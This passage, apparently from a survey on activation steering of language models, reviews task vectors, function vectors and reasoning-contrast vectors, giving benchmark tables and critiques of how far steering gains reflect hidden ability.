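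For the country-to-capital task, they would first run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, Peru →", and record the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ. They would then run the model on "Egypt →" alone and, at layer L, replace the residual stream at the arrow with the recorded vector:

h ← θ

The dummy query keeps information about Egypt out of θ, and the second run gives the upper layers no access to the examples. The substitution also overwrites any information about Egypt already stored at the arrow's position, so the later layers must retrieve the country again from its own token.

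The layer L is the method's only setting, and Hendel and colleagues chose it on a separate development set. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all seven models they tested, which had 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The 18 tasks all had one-token answers and covered letter manipulation, translation, grammar and facts. On average, the task vector kept 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, while the bare query reached only 10–20%. The table shows percentage accuracy on the country-to-capital task for four of the models.

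| Model | Bare query | With task vector | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 19 | 72 | 80 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 21 | 76 | 82 |
| LLaMA-7B | 28 | 82 | 80 |
| LLaMA-13B | 17 | 84 | 86 |

The vector closes 87% of the gap between the query alone and the few-shot prompt for GPT-J (53 of 61 points) and 97% for LLaMA-13B (67 of 69).

The vector did less well on some other tasks than these averages suggest. On LLaMA-13B, it reached at least 90% of the few-shot prompt's accuracy on 10 of the 18 tasks. It scored 54% on French-to-English translation, compared with 72% for the few-shot prompt, and 34% on naming the previous letter of the alphabet, compared with 50%. On Pythia-2.8B, the vector scored 26% on English-to-Spanish translation, compared with 76% for the few-shot prompt.

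In another experiment, Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of one task and inserted the task vector from a conflicting one. When the examples called for the last item of a list and the vector came from a task that called for the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. For two other conflicting pairs, it followed the vector 77% and 95% of the time. The later layers therefore rely mainly on the vector, even with the examples in the prompt.

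### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the task in the outputs of individual attention heads. They began with a simpler experiment, in which they averaged GPT-J's residual stream over few-shot prompts for antonyms and added the average at layer 12 while the model processed a single new word. GPT-J then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they built a vector from only those heads that turned out to matter for the task:

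1. For each task t and head j, they average the head's output at the last token over 100 ten-shot prompts that the model answers correctly. Call this average a(j, t).
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "Japan → Santiago, Chile → Tokyo, Egypt →", so that the examples no longer show how countries and answers correspond.
3. While the model reads the scrambled prompt, they replace the output of one head with a(j, t) and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises: effect(j) = P("Cairo", head j replaced) − P("Cairo").
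4. They average this effect over 25 scrambled prompts per task and over all tasks, and keep the set A of heads with the largest averages.

The function vector for task t is the sum of the average outputs of those heads:

v(t) = Σ a(j, t), summed over the heads j in A

Suppose the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10 on the scrambled prompt and 0.25 once one head's output is replaced. That head's effect on this prompt is 0.15. If replacing another head's output leaves the probability at 0.10, that head has no effect on this prompt, and it is left out of the sum if the same is true on other prompts. The ranking averages over tasks, so every task uses the same heads, and only their average outputs differ.

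Todd and colleagues kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, because adding more brought little further gain on most tasks. For Llama-2-70B they kept 100 of 5,120. They then added the function vector v(t) to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J).

Both methods use a vector v to change an activation h by the formula h ← βh + αv. A function vector is added to the existing activation (β = 1), as in ordinary steering, while a task vector replaces it (β = 0). The original experiments set the steering strength α to 1 for both.

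The table gives average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, country to capital, English to French, past tense and plurals. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Bare query | With function vector | Scrambled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

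Todd and colleagues scored only the queries that the model answered correctly with ten examples in the prompt. Few-shot accuracy is therefore 100%, and the vector's 57.5% is a little over half of what the examples achieved. Including the other queries for GPT-J barely changed the results. The vector does much better on scrambled prompts, probably because these still show what kind of word the answer should be.

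Of the six tasks, GPT-J scored highest on country to capital, at 83.2% on the bare query, and lowest on past tense, at 19.7%. On 34 other tasks, GPT-J averaged 46.1% and Llama-2-70B 74.2%.

A country-to-capital vector could work just by making the names of capitals more likely. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector into next-token probabilities, the top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. To test how much this explains, they built a second vector that favored the same 100 top words by the same amounts. It scored 58.1% on country to capital (standard deviation 18.5 points across runs), compared with 83.2% for the function vector. On antonyms, capitalization, translation into French and past tense, the corresponding vectors scored only 4–6%. Making certain words more likely therefore explains much of the effect for capitals but almost none of it for the other four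 tasks.

They also give a short argument that the antonym vector cannot be a fixed shift from one word's representation to another's. If adding v turned "big" into "small", it would also have to turn "small" into "big":

big + v = small and small + v = big

Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so the shift would have to be zero. But one vector does produce antonyms in both directions, so the later layers must perform a nonlinear computation that the vector triggers. Consistent with this, adding the vector near the top of the model, where few layers remain, had almost no effect.

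### The rerun on 36 models

The original experiments tested task vectors on seven models and function vectors on five, all from the GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, LLaMA and Llama 2 families. Da Silva and colleagues reran both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 word-pair tasks: antonyms, past tense, country to capital, and translation to and from English for French, Spanish, German and Italian.

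For function vectors, they tested each task on 50 word pairs, trying 8 numbers of heads (from 2 to 1,024), 8 steering strengths (from 0.5 to 64) and every layer. For a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, that makes 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 combinations. They also report results for "default" settings close to the original ones, with a strength of 1 and one of two head counts, but still with the best layer. For task vectors, they only had to choose the layer. They could not test task vectors on Gemma 2 or OLMo 2 because of software changes.

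They divide each vector's best accuracy on the query alone by the same model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which this ratio passes each threshold.

| Method | At least 50% of five-shot accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, full search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
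| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

For a model that scores 80% with five examples, the 90% threshold is 72% accuracy. Function vectors with default settings reached the threshold in only one pair in five. A full search raised this to about half, and task vectors reached it in about a third. Even with the full search, a quarter of the pairs didn't reach half of five-shot accuracy.

The measure favors the vectors in several ways. It doesn't subtract the model's score on a bare query, which in the original task-vector experiments was 28% for LLaMA-7B on capitals, already 35% of its few-shot score. The function vectors also come from ten-shot prompts, which slightly outperform the five-shot prompts they are compared with. Most importantly, the best of up to 2,048 settings is chosen on the same 50 pairs that supply the score. The standard error of a single score on 50 pairs is about 7 points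 when accuracy is near 50%, so the highest of many scores is partly luck. The 52% for function vectors is therefore probably too high, and comparing it with the 35% for task vectors is unfair to task vectors, which had far fewer settings to choose from.

The rerun's failure to reach 90% does not contradict the original results. On GPT-J, the function vectors of Todd and colleagues passed half of ten-shot performance on only two of the six main tasks, and reached 90% on none. The rerun's default settings passed half of five-shot accuracy in 47% of pairs, which is similar. The original papers showed that adding the vectors works far better than using the query alone, and the rerun confirms this for many models. It also shows that the size of the effect varies so much between models that results on one do little to predict results on another.

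Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layer and head counts, vocabulary sizes, context lengths and attention types, and found no pattern that explained which models respond, though model size and post-training do affect the results. Translation from English was hard to induce with function vectors in many models. Task vectors often gave high accuracy at the best layer but low average accuracy across layers, so a user who picks the wrong layer may see no effect.

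### Do a few heads carry the task?

Todd and colleagues concluded that a small number of attention heads transport a compact representation of the task. In the rerun, this held for GPT-J on the country-to-capital task, where a vector built from 2 of the model's 448 heads came close to the best score. But Mistral-7B v0.3's function vector had no useful effect on the same task until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512.

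A vector built from half of a model's heads doesn't support the idea that a few specialized heads are enough. It is closer to an average of everything the attention layers write, which resembles the simple averaging that Todd and colleagues started from. The small size of vectors built from few heads doesn't fully explain the difference, because the search also tried strengths of up to 64. However, the ranking scores each head on its own. If several heads hold the same information, replacing one might change little, so the method could rank them all low even if a small group of them would be enough. The Mistral result therefore shows that this procedure didn't find a few sufficient heads, but a better procedure might.

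Across models, the antonym, past-tense, capitals and translation-into-English tasks worked best with relatively few heads, while translation from English improved with 64 or 128.

### Vectors made from instructions

A prompt can also give the same task as an instruction, such as "Map each country to its capital city". If a model represented tasks in one common form, instructions and examples should produce similar vectors from the same heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They used 50 of the earlier word tasks, mainly with base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

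They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, to write many candidate instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. To rank the heads, they needed an equivalent of the scrambled examples, so they replaced the instruction with either a random token sequence to which the model assigns about the same probability as the instruction, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for a different task. The rest followed the original procedure, with 20 heads and the vector added a third of the way through the model's layers.

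In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. They generally worked better in post-trained models, and they failed on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, apparently because the fixed layer was a poor choice for it. In three of the cases, a vector taken from a post-trained model steered the base version almost as well as it steered the post-trained model.

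The heads found with instructions were mostly different from those found with examples. The top 20 heads for each kind of prompt had 7 in common in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. That is still more than chance, since two random sets of 20 heads out of 1,024 would share 0.4 on average. Individual heads also had smaller effects with instructions than with examples, which suggests that the information is spread over more of the model.

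Adding both vectors at once usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone. The two may carry complementary information, but part of the benefit comes from stronger steering, since Davidson and colleagues found that adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models. Either way, the results are evidence against the idea that a single set of heads carries the task however the user presents it.

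### Vectors from a single prompt

The function vectors described so far average over many prompts, which hides how the examples in any one prompt contribute. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, instead compute a separate vector for each prompt, by summing the outputs of the selected heads on that prompt alone. They then compute a vector vᵢ for each example by blocking the last token from attending to all the other examples. Their main finding, reported mostly for Gemma-2-2B, is that the vector for the full prompt is close to a weighted sum of these:

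v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Wang and colleagues fit one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so an example's weight depends only on its position. Even so, the weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the true vector and explained at least 87.5% of its variance. Adding this sum to queries without examples recovered most of the true vector's accuracy, with each vector measured at its best layer and strength. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a separate study, similarly conjectures that task vectors form as linear combinations of the examples in the prompt.

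The choice of examples matters most when some of them fit more than one task. "USA → USA", for instance, fits both capitalizing a word and copying it. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two-thirds of the examples were ambiguous and found that the selected heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This preference weakened but persisted when they blocked the examples from attending to one another, so some of it comes from the examples themselves.

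If a function vector is roughly a weighted sum of what each example contributes, it probably contains little that the examples don't already provide, which limits what it is likely to reveal about a model's ability.

### What a closed zero-shot gap shows about ability

In these experiments, the bare query doesn't specify the task. "Egypt →" could call for a capital, a continent, a language or a translation, so even a model that can name the capital has no basis for choosing that answer. Hendel and colleagues' results include two list tasks that show this problem. Given only a list of letters and an arrow, LLaMA-7B produced the first letter 87% of the time and the last letter 3% of the time. With task vectors, it scored 98% and 100%, respectively. The 97-point gain on the last letter reflects a change in the task the model inferred, since the 3% score isn't evidence that it couldn't copy the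 last letter of a list.

A gain from such a vector shows that the model has the knowledge in its weights. A single vector works for many countries, and the task-vector method extracts it using a dummy query instead of the tested country. The vector may make capitals more likely in general, but the link between Egypt and Cairo has to come from the model.

However, a few examples in the prompt already show the same thing without access to the model's activations. The usual criterion for success does not require a vector to beat the few-shot score. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed when it beats the zero-shot score and comes close to the few-shot score. The function-vector method is tied even more closely to few-shot performance, because it averages only over prompts that the model already answers correctly. A vector that closed the whole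 gap on these tasks would only match the few-shot prompt's score, and in most model-task pairs the vectors in the rerun scored lower.

To be evidence of hidden ability, a vector would need to beat the best available prompt. A few results might meet this standard. With a task vector, GPT-J named the next letter of the alphabet correctly every time, compared with 86% for the few-shot prompt, and Pythia-12B scored 96%, compared with 76%. Todd and colleagues found larger gains by adding and subtracting function vectors. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in this list", they took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for giving the capital of the first item, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. On GPT-J, the combined vector scored 60%, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples of the combined task and 15% for a function vector extracted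 from those examples.

The combined vectors beat the ten-shot prompt on three of the eight list tasks and did worse on the other five, sometimes much worse. For translating the last word into French, they scored 6% against the prompt's 45%. The comparison included only one kind of prompt. Ten examples may not make a two-step task clear, and a written instruction might have closed the gap on the three tasks where the vectors did better. The results are therefore evidence that ten examples don't always bring out everything GPT-J can do, but not that steering is needed.

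All the original tests also use short answers, which a model can produce in one step once it has identified the task. Hendel and colleagues left open whether a single vector could also work for arithmetic reasoning, which may take many intermediate steps and where identifying the task is only a small part of the difficulty.

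## Vectors taken from contrasts between good and poor reasoning

For multi-step mathematics and logic problems, other researchers have looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates good reasoning from poor reasoning, and have steered models along it while they answer. Reported gains on GSM8K range from less than 1 percentage point to almost 39. Most of that spread comes from the starting condition, as models gain a lot when the prompt tells them to answer without showing their work and much less when they already write out their reasoning.

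### Choosing what to contrast

Building a contrast vector requires examples of poor reasoning as well as good, and it isn't obvious what the poor examples should be. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, considered three options. They rejected asking the model for a wrong answer, because giving one on request might itself count as good reasoning. The second option was questions that the model fails, but a model can fail a question without reasoning poorly. If it continues "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to" with "Carl", it has made no logical error, although the expected answer is "Mary". The third option was strings of 75 random characters, which give a contrast between ordinary text and noise. They tested failed questions and random strings on Mistral-7B-Instruct and two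 small Pythia models, adding the first principal component of the paired differences to the residual stream at the middle layer.

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, also contrast questions a model gets right with questions it gets wrong. They ask the model for an answer without an explanation, grade it, and record the output of every attention head at the last token of the prompt. For GSM8K and MATH, they keep 800 right and 800 wrong cases. Each head's direction is the difference between its mean outputs on the right and wrong cases, and the steering step is the same as in ITI. The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder on average, so these directions may partly reflect difficulty.

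*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by pairing right and wrong solutions to the same question. Its method, AdaRAS, steers individual neurons in the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Among neurons whose average activation is positive in right solutions and negative in wrong ones, or the reverse, it steers the 50 with the largest differences, about 0.03% of the model's neurons. A separate classifier predicts from the question whether the model will fail, and AdaRAS steers only when the prediction is failure.

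Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, run each training question with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step" and take the difference in activations. They don't use the correctness of the answers to build the vector. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, pair logical arguments about everyday things with the same arguments written in letters ("All A are B").

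### The gains, and what remains after chain of thought

Scores in the table are percentages, and differences are in percentage points. SVAMP contains one-step arithmetic word problems, and AQuA-RAT contains multiple-choice algebra problems. "Chain of thought" is the unsteered model's score when prompted to show its working. The syllogism rows use a stricter score than plain accuracy, explained in the last part of this section.

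| Study | Model | Benchmark | Starting prompt | Before | After | Gain | Chain of thought | After minus chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | Direct | 66.8 | 83.7 | +16.9 | 83.4 | +0.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | Direct | 81.0 | 85.7 | +4.7 | 85.0 | +0.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | Direct | 42.4 | 45.2 | +2.8 | 47.0 | −1.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | Direct | 76.2 | 89.8 | +13.6 | 92.3 | −2.5 |
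| | Gemma-4-12B | GSM8K | Direct | 49.4 | 88.0 | +38.6 | 96.1 | −8.1 |
| | Gemma-4-12B | SVAMP | Direct | 74.7 | 79.3 | +4.6 | 94.3 | −15.0 |
| Kayan and Zhang | Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | Told not to elaborate | 11 | 21 | +10 | 71 | −50 |
| | Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | Neutral | 68 | 78 | +10 | 71 | +7 |
| | Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | Chain of thought | 71 | 78 | +7 | 71 | +7 |
| | Llama-3-8B | AQuA-RAT | Chain of thought | 49 | 53 | +4 | 49 | +4 |
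| Dong and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | Chain of thought | 88.3 | 89.1 | +0.8 | 88.3 | +0.8 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | Chain of thought | 84.8 | 86.4 | +1.6 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | Chain of thought | 47.8 | 60.9 | +13.0 | 47.8 | +13.0 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | Chain of thought | 40.9 | 54.5 | +13.6 | 40.9 | +13.6 |
| Maraia and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | Syllogisms | Direct | 50.8 | 95.4 | +44.6 | 81.7 | +13.7 |
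| | Gemma-2-9B | Syllogisms | Direct | 51.8 | 98.0 | +46.2 | 69.9 | +28.1 |
| | Mistral-7B | Syllogisms | Direct | 30.2 | 96.1 | +65.9 | 34.3 | +61.8 |

The table omits the results of Højer and colleagues because they plot their accuracies without giving the numbers. Mistral's gain on GSM8K was small and appeared only at negative steering strengths. The Pythia models did too poorly on GSM8K and the logic task for steering to be tested on them, but they improved slightly at completing sentences with the right name.

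The COMPASS abstract gives an average gain of 16 points on GSM8K. The gain averages 15.3 points for Llama and Qwen, and 23.0 for all three models. However, the steered direct answers score 3.4 points lower than chain of thought on average across the three models, and Llama's lead of 0.3 points is well within sampling error. Dutta and colleagues don't add their vector to a chain-of-thought prompt, so their results don't show whether it can improve reasoning the model already writes out.

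Their method does shorten the output. The steered Qwen3-4B averaged 68 tokens on SVAMP, compared with 224 for chain of thought, and the steered Llama averaged 515 on MATH-500, compared with 788. They don't include a prompt that asks for brief working, which might shorten the output as much.

Kayan and Zhang report the clearest gain over chain of thought alone, 7 points on GSM8K, which is about four standard errors even if one treats the two runs as independent. But their chain-of-thought prompt is only the phrase "Let's think step by step", and their model scored 71% with it. Dutta and colleagues got 83.4% from the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B with a more detailed prompt. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a better prompt might have produced part of the gain without steering. Their 4-point gain on AQuA-RAT is about 10 of 254 questions, which is within the noise.

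Kayan and Zhang also tested five tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and most scores hardly moved. The biggest gain on the 8-billion-parameter model was 7.5 points, on a geometry task with a neutral prompt, but the 70-billion-parameter version lost 0.4 points in the same comparison. A reported gain of 6.2 points on physics is a difference of one question out of 16.

Dong and colleagues use chain of thought in all their baselines. Steering gained 13 points on AIME, but those gains are 3 extra problems out of 23 and 3 out of 22. Across all six of their mathematics benchmarks, it added 36 correct answers on 2,105 problems, a gain of only 1.7 points. Some of that gain may come from choosing the steering strength by search.

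Other experiments in the same paper show that the AIME scores are unstable. When Dong and colleagues removed the phrase "Let's think step by step" from the prompt, the unsteered model lost 4 problems on AIME 2024 and gained 2 on AIME 2025, and steering no longer helped on AIME 2025. Steering randomly chosen neurons lowered the score by 3 problems on each test, as much as AdaRAS had raised it. When they averaged four runs with random sampling on a 4-billion-parameter thinking model, steering raised AIME 2024 from 60.9% to 62.0% and AIME 2025 from 75.0% to 76.1%, a smaller gain of about 1 point on each.

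Dong and colleagues also compare AdaRAS with two other ways to improve scores on AIME 2024 and 2025. A prompt with three worked examples scored 39.1% and 31.8%, below the plain chain-of-thought prompt, and a majority vote over four sampled answers scored 47.8% and 50.0%. AdaRAS scored higher than both, but by at most 5 problems on each exam.

### Why direct answers leave the most room

When a model writes out its working, it can use each intermediate result in the next step. When it answers directly, it has to do the whole calculation before the first token of the answer. Kayan and Zhang's unsteered model scored 11% on GSM8K when prompted to answer immediately and 68% when given no instruction about reasoning. An intervention that made the model write out its working could therefore raise its score by as much as 57 points without improving its reasoning.

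The way Dutta and colleagues select attention heads suggests that COMPASS works largely in this way. They look at the first token of each answer on the training questions. Let p₊ be the frequency of each possible first token among right answers and p₋ the frequency among wrong ones. The difference, Δp = p₊ − p₋, is positive for tokens that tend to start right answers. They then score each head i:

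sᵢ = Δp · Wδᵢ

Here δᵢ is the vector that shifting the head adds to the residual stream per unit of steering strength. The matrix W converts a residual-stream vector into a score for every possible next token.

Suppose 70% of right answers start with "To" and 10% with "$", while 30% of wrong answers start with "To" and 50% with "$". Then Δp is +0.4 for "To" and −0.4 for "$". A head that raises the score of "To" by 2 and lowers that of "$" by 1 gets a total of 0.4 × 2 + (−0.4) × (−1) = 1.2. A head that raises both scores by 2 gets zero, because it doesn't favor the opening more common in right answers. COMPASS steers the eight heads with the highest totals within a chosen range of layers.

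In the real data, right answers mostly started with "To" and wrong ones with "$". "To" usually opens a derivation, as in "To find the total milk collected, we need to calculate...". In one GSM8K problem, half of 30 sheep give 1 kg of milk a day and the other half give 2 kg. The unsteered Llama answered 15 kg. The steered model calculated 15 kg for one half and 30 kg for the other, then added them to get 45 kg. Steering also lengthened answers from 93 tokens to 143 for Llama on GSM8K and from 3 to 51 for Gemma on SVAMP.

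The location of the selected heads supports the same reading. When Dutta and colleagues compared ranges of layers, their method picked only the last layer in Llama and the last two in Qwen. So little of the network remains after that point that a constant shift can do little more than make some next tokens more likely. Function vectors barely work there because they need the later layers to carry out the task. COMPASS probably works in these last layers because choosing a different opening is enough, and the model can do the rest without steering. Starting each answer with "To" and applying no steering would be a simple test of this, but Dutta and colleagues don't report one.

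The wording of the direct prompt also affects the size of the gain. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's direct answers scored 42 points higher with Dutta and colleagues' prompt than in experiments by He and colleagues, who steered with sparse-autoencoder features. The two studies' chain-of-thought scores differ by only 4 points. Because He and colleagues started from a lower direct-answer score, their gain from steering was almost three times as large, even though their steered model scored 10 points lower than Dutta and colleagues' did.

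Longer answers don't explain every gain. With AdaRAS, the average length of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning chains on GSM8K barely changed, from 939 words to 906. On AQuA-RAT, Kayan and Zhang's steering shortened the chain-of-thought answers from an average of 276 tokens to 258 and cut the standard deviation from 358 to 146. The large original spread means some unsteered answers were extremely long, so part of the small gain there may come from avoiding rambling or repetitive answers.

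### Reversed signs and random directions

Reversing a vector tests whether its direction matters. Dutta and colleagues found that their vector raised Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 65.0% to 82.9% and that its reverse lowered it to 46.8%. (The starting scores in these tests are 1 to 2 points below those in the table.) On MATH-500, the reversed vector cut Qwen's score from 53.8% to 28.0%. A vector that helped only by disturbing the model would be unlikely to have such opposite effects, so the direction clearly matters. But we can't conclude from this that the direction represents correctness, because a vector that encouraged the model to write out its working would have the same effect, and its reverse would make the model answer immediately.

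They also ran two controls with Llama on MATH-500, where the method gains little. One used a random direction of the same size in the selected heads, and the other used the correctness direction in randomly chosen heads. The unsteered model scored 40.8%, the full method 45.0%, the random heads 41.1% and the random direction 39.7%. The full method solved about 20 more of the 500 problems than the random-heads control. The same controls would have been more informative on GSM8K, where the gain is much larger.

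The same study also tested steering the heads whose outputs best predict whether an answer will be right, as ITI does. This raised Llama's GSM8K score by 7 points but cut its MATH-500 score from 42.4% to 23.6% and halved Gemma's GSM8K score. An activation can therefore predict correctness without being a useful place to intervene.

The negative strength that Højer and colleagues needed on GSM8K is less strange than it looks. A principal component picks out a line, and a line has no preferred end. If c is the component, then −c is equally valid, because the squared projection of any x is the same for both:

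(c · x)² = (−c · x)²

Steering with c at strength −2.6 is identical to steering with −c at +2.6. The formula has no step that orients the component towards successful reasoning, so the minus sign may be an arbitrary result of the calculation. If c were a difference of means, the sign would matter, and a gain at negative strength would mean that pushing the model towards its failures, or towards noise, had helped.

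Because the component has no built-in sign, the researchers had to find the helpful direction by measuring accuracy at many strengths. The accuracy curve on GSM8K was also jagged. At strength −2.6, Mistral correctly calculated that a candle lit from 1 pm to 5 pm burns for four hours, where the unsteered model had counted five. At +3, it subtracted 30% from 180 and got 120 instead of 126, on a different problem that it had previously got right. These examples show that steering in either direction can change calculations, but not that either direction represents "reasoning".

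Kayan and Zhang ran a check that turns out to test nothing. For each question, they build the steering vector by projecting the activation h onto each of k cluster averages μⱼ and adding the results:

v = Σ (h · μⱼ / ‖μⱼ‖²) μⱼ

They found that rescaling every μⱼ to length 1 left accuracy unchanged, and concluded that direction matters more than magnitude. But the length of μⱼ cancels in the formula, so rescaling does not change v and could not have changed accuracy.

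The cluster averages also point in nearly the same direction, only 8 to 22 degrees apart. If they all lay along one unit vector u, the formula would reduce to v = k(h · u)u, and steering would multiply the component of h along u by 1 + αk. With k = 4 and α = 0.25, a component of 2 becomes 4, and a component of 0 stays at 0. The method therefore mostly amplifies whatever part of the difference between step-by-step and neutral prompts is already present in h. It beat a plain difference of means by only 3 or 4 points on GSM8K.

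### Vectors that work on other tasks

Højer and colleagues also derived a vector from bAbI, a set of short deduction puzzles, and applied it to GSM8K. In a typical puzzle, the model is told that mice are afraid of wolves and that Gertrude is a mouse, and must work out what Gertrude fears. The bAbI vector raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy almost exactly as much as the GSM8K vector did, and the GSM8K vector also helped on bAbI. Højer and colleagues suggest that the vectors capture something the two tasks have in common.

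The vectors might share a general state of careful reasoning, or something simpler, such as a tendency to follow the format of the task. They can't share a method for arithmetic, since the deduction puzzles contain none. In the experiments that use random strings as negative examples, both vectors would largely contrast meaningful text with noise, whatever the task, so some transfer would be expected. Højer and colleagues report no random-vector control, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the contrast.

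Dong and colleagues found the same lack of specificity. Neurons they identified on AIME problems worked 0.3 to 1.1 points better on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC-12 (another mathematics contest) than neurons identified on those benchmarks. The AIME neurons also helped with programming problems. Dong and colleagues read this as evidence of general reasoning mechanisms. The differences are too small to rank the two sets of neurons, but they suggest that the source of the vector matters little.

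Dutta and colleagues applied the vectors, heads and strengths chosen on one benchmark to another, without refitting. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, Llama rose from 60.4% to 71.1% and Qwen from 65.6% to 80.4%. On HARP, a harder set of competition problems, Qwen rose from 35.4% to 49.1%, but Llama rose only from 21.5% to 22.7%, below the 27.1% it reached with chain of thought. A vector that only encouraged the model to show its working should also transfer to any mathematics benchmark where showing working helps, so this transfer isn't strong evidence that the vector represents correct reasoning.

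### Syllogisms, fine-tuning and post-training

A syllogism can be valid while its conclusion is absurd, or invalid while its conclusion is true. All flowers need water and roses need water, but it doesn't follow that roses are flowers. Language models often judge such arguments by whether the conclusion sounds right. Maraia and colleagues therefore lower a model's accuracy according to how far it depends on plausibility:

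score = accuracy × (1 − gap)

The gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments whose validity matches their plausibility and arguments where the two conflict. A model that gets 95% of the first kind and 65% of the second has a gap of 30 points. If there are equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 80% and its penalized score is 0.80 × (1 − 0.30) = 56%. This formula enlarges the gains, so Qwen-2.5-7B's penalized score rose by more than 40 points while its plain accuracy rose by 15.

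The method doesn't use a fixed steering vector. It reads the residual stream at the last token in five or six middle layers and passes it to small neural networks, one per layer. Each network predicts what the activation would have been if the argument had been written in letters. The model then reads the argument again, and the method blends the prediction ĥ into its activations:

h ← (1 − α)h + αĥ

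Steering came close to fine-tuning on two models and beat it on the third. On the same split of the English data, steering scored 95.0% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 98.3% for Gemma-2-9B and 94.8% for Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning scored 98.6%, 98.8% and 88.1%, and chain of thought scored 81.7%, 69.9% and 34.3%. The comparison with chain of thought is uneven, because steering and fine-tuning both used around 1,850 labelled syllogisms, while the chain-of-thought prompt contained no examples and told the model to be concise and finish within a few sentences.

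The labelled examples may explain much of the gain. In training, the networks learn to move each argument towards letter versions with the same validity and away from those with the opposite validity. To do this, they must determine whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model is supposed to answer. A simple classifier trained on the same activations could determine this correctly about 95% of the time in English. When Maraia and colleagues trained separate networks for valid and invalid arguments and used the true label to pick one, accuracy reached about 100% in English and six other widely spoken languages. The network may thus be supplying the model with the answer, as a vector optimised on correct answers can.

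Another comparison supports this interpretation. Without steering, Qwen-2.5-7B got 83.3% of the letter syllogisms right. If steering only made it treat everyday arguments like letter arguments, its steered accuracy on everyday arguments should be near that figure, but it was 1.15 times as high. Maraia and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to reduced noise in the predicted activations, but the labels are a more likely explanation.

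The method generalises beyond English, the only language used to train the networks. The average score of the six steered models rose from 47.8% to 85.6% on French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese, and from 52.0% to 68.4% on Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The models must therefore represent something about validity in similar ways across languages, which is good evidence of existing ability that plain questions don't bring out. However, steering lowered scores on a multilingual version of MMLU, particularly on factual subjects, so a user would need to switch it off for other work.

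Some stronger claims about steering and post-training are much less well documented. One blog post reports that, after steering along the difference between reasoning and memorization tasks, Llama-3.2-1B beat its instruction-tuned version on MMLU-Pro and came close to a reasoning-trained model that scored about 23%. The post covers one benchmark, gives the result for the best layer and includes no random-vector control.

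## Sparse-autoencoder features tied to reasoning

A contrast vector contains everything that differs on average between two sets of texts, so a vector for good reasoning may also include a preference for certain opening words. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might separate these differences, because researchers can inspect and amplify their features one at a time. Several groups have steered models with features that appear to be tied to reasoning. In models that already write out their reasoning, most reported gains are between 1 and 5 percentage points. On two Gemma 2 models, starting the answer with a particular word worked about as well as steering with the feature, and a 2026 critique argues that many of these features respond to particular words.

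### Training the autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f of feature activations, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of the matrix D, written dᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimize this loss over many activations:

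loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

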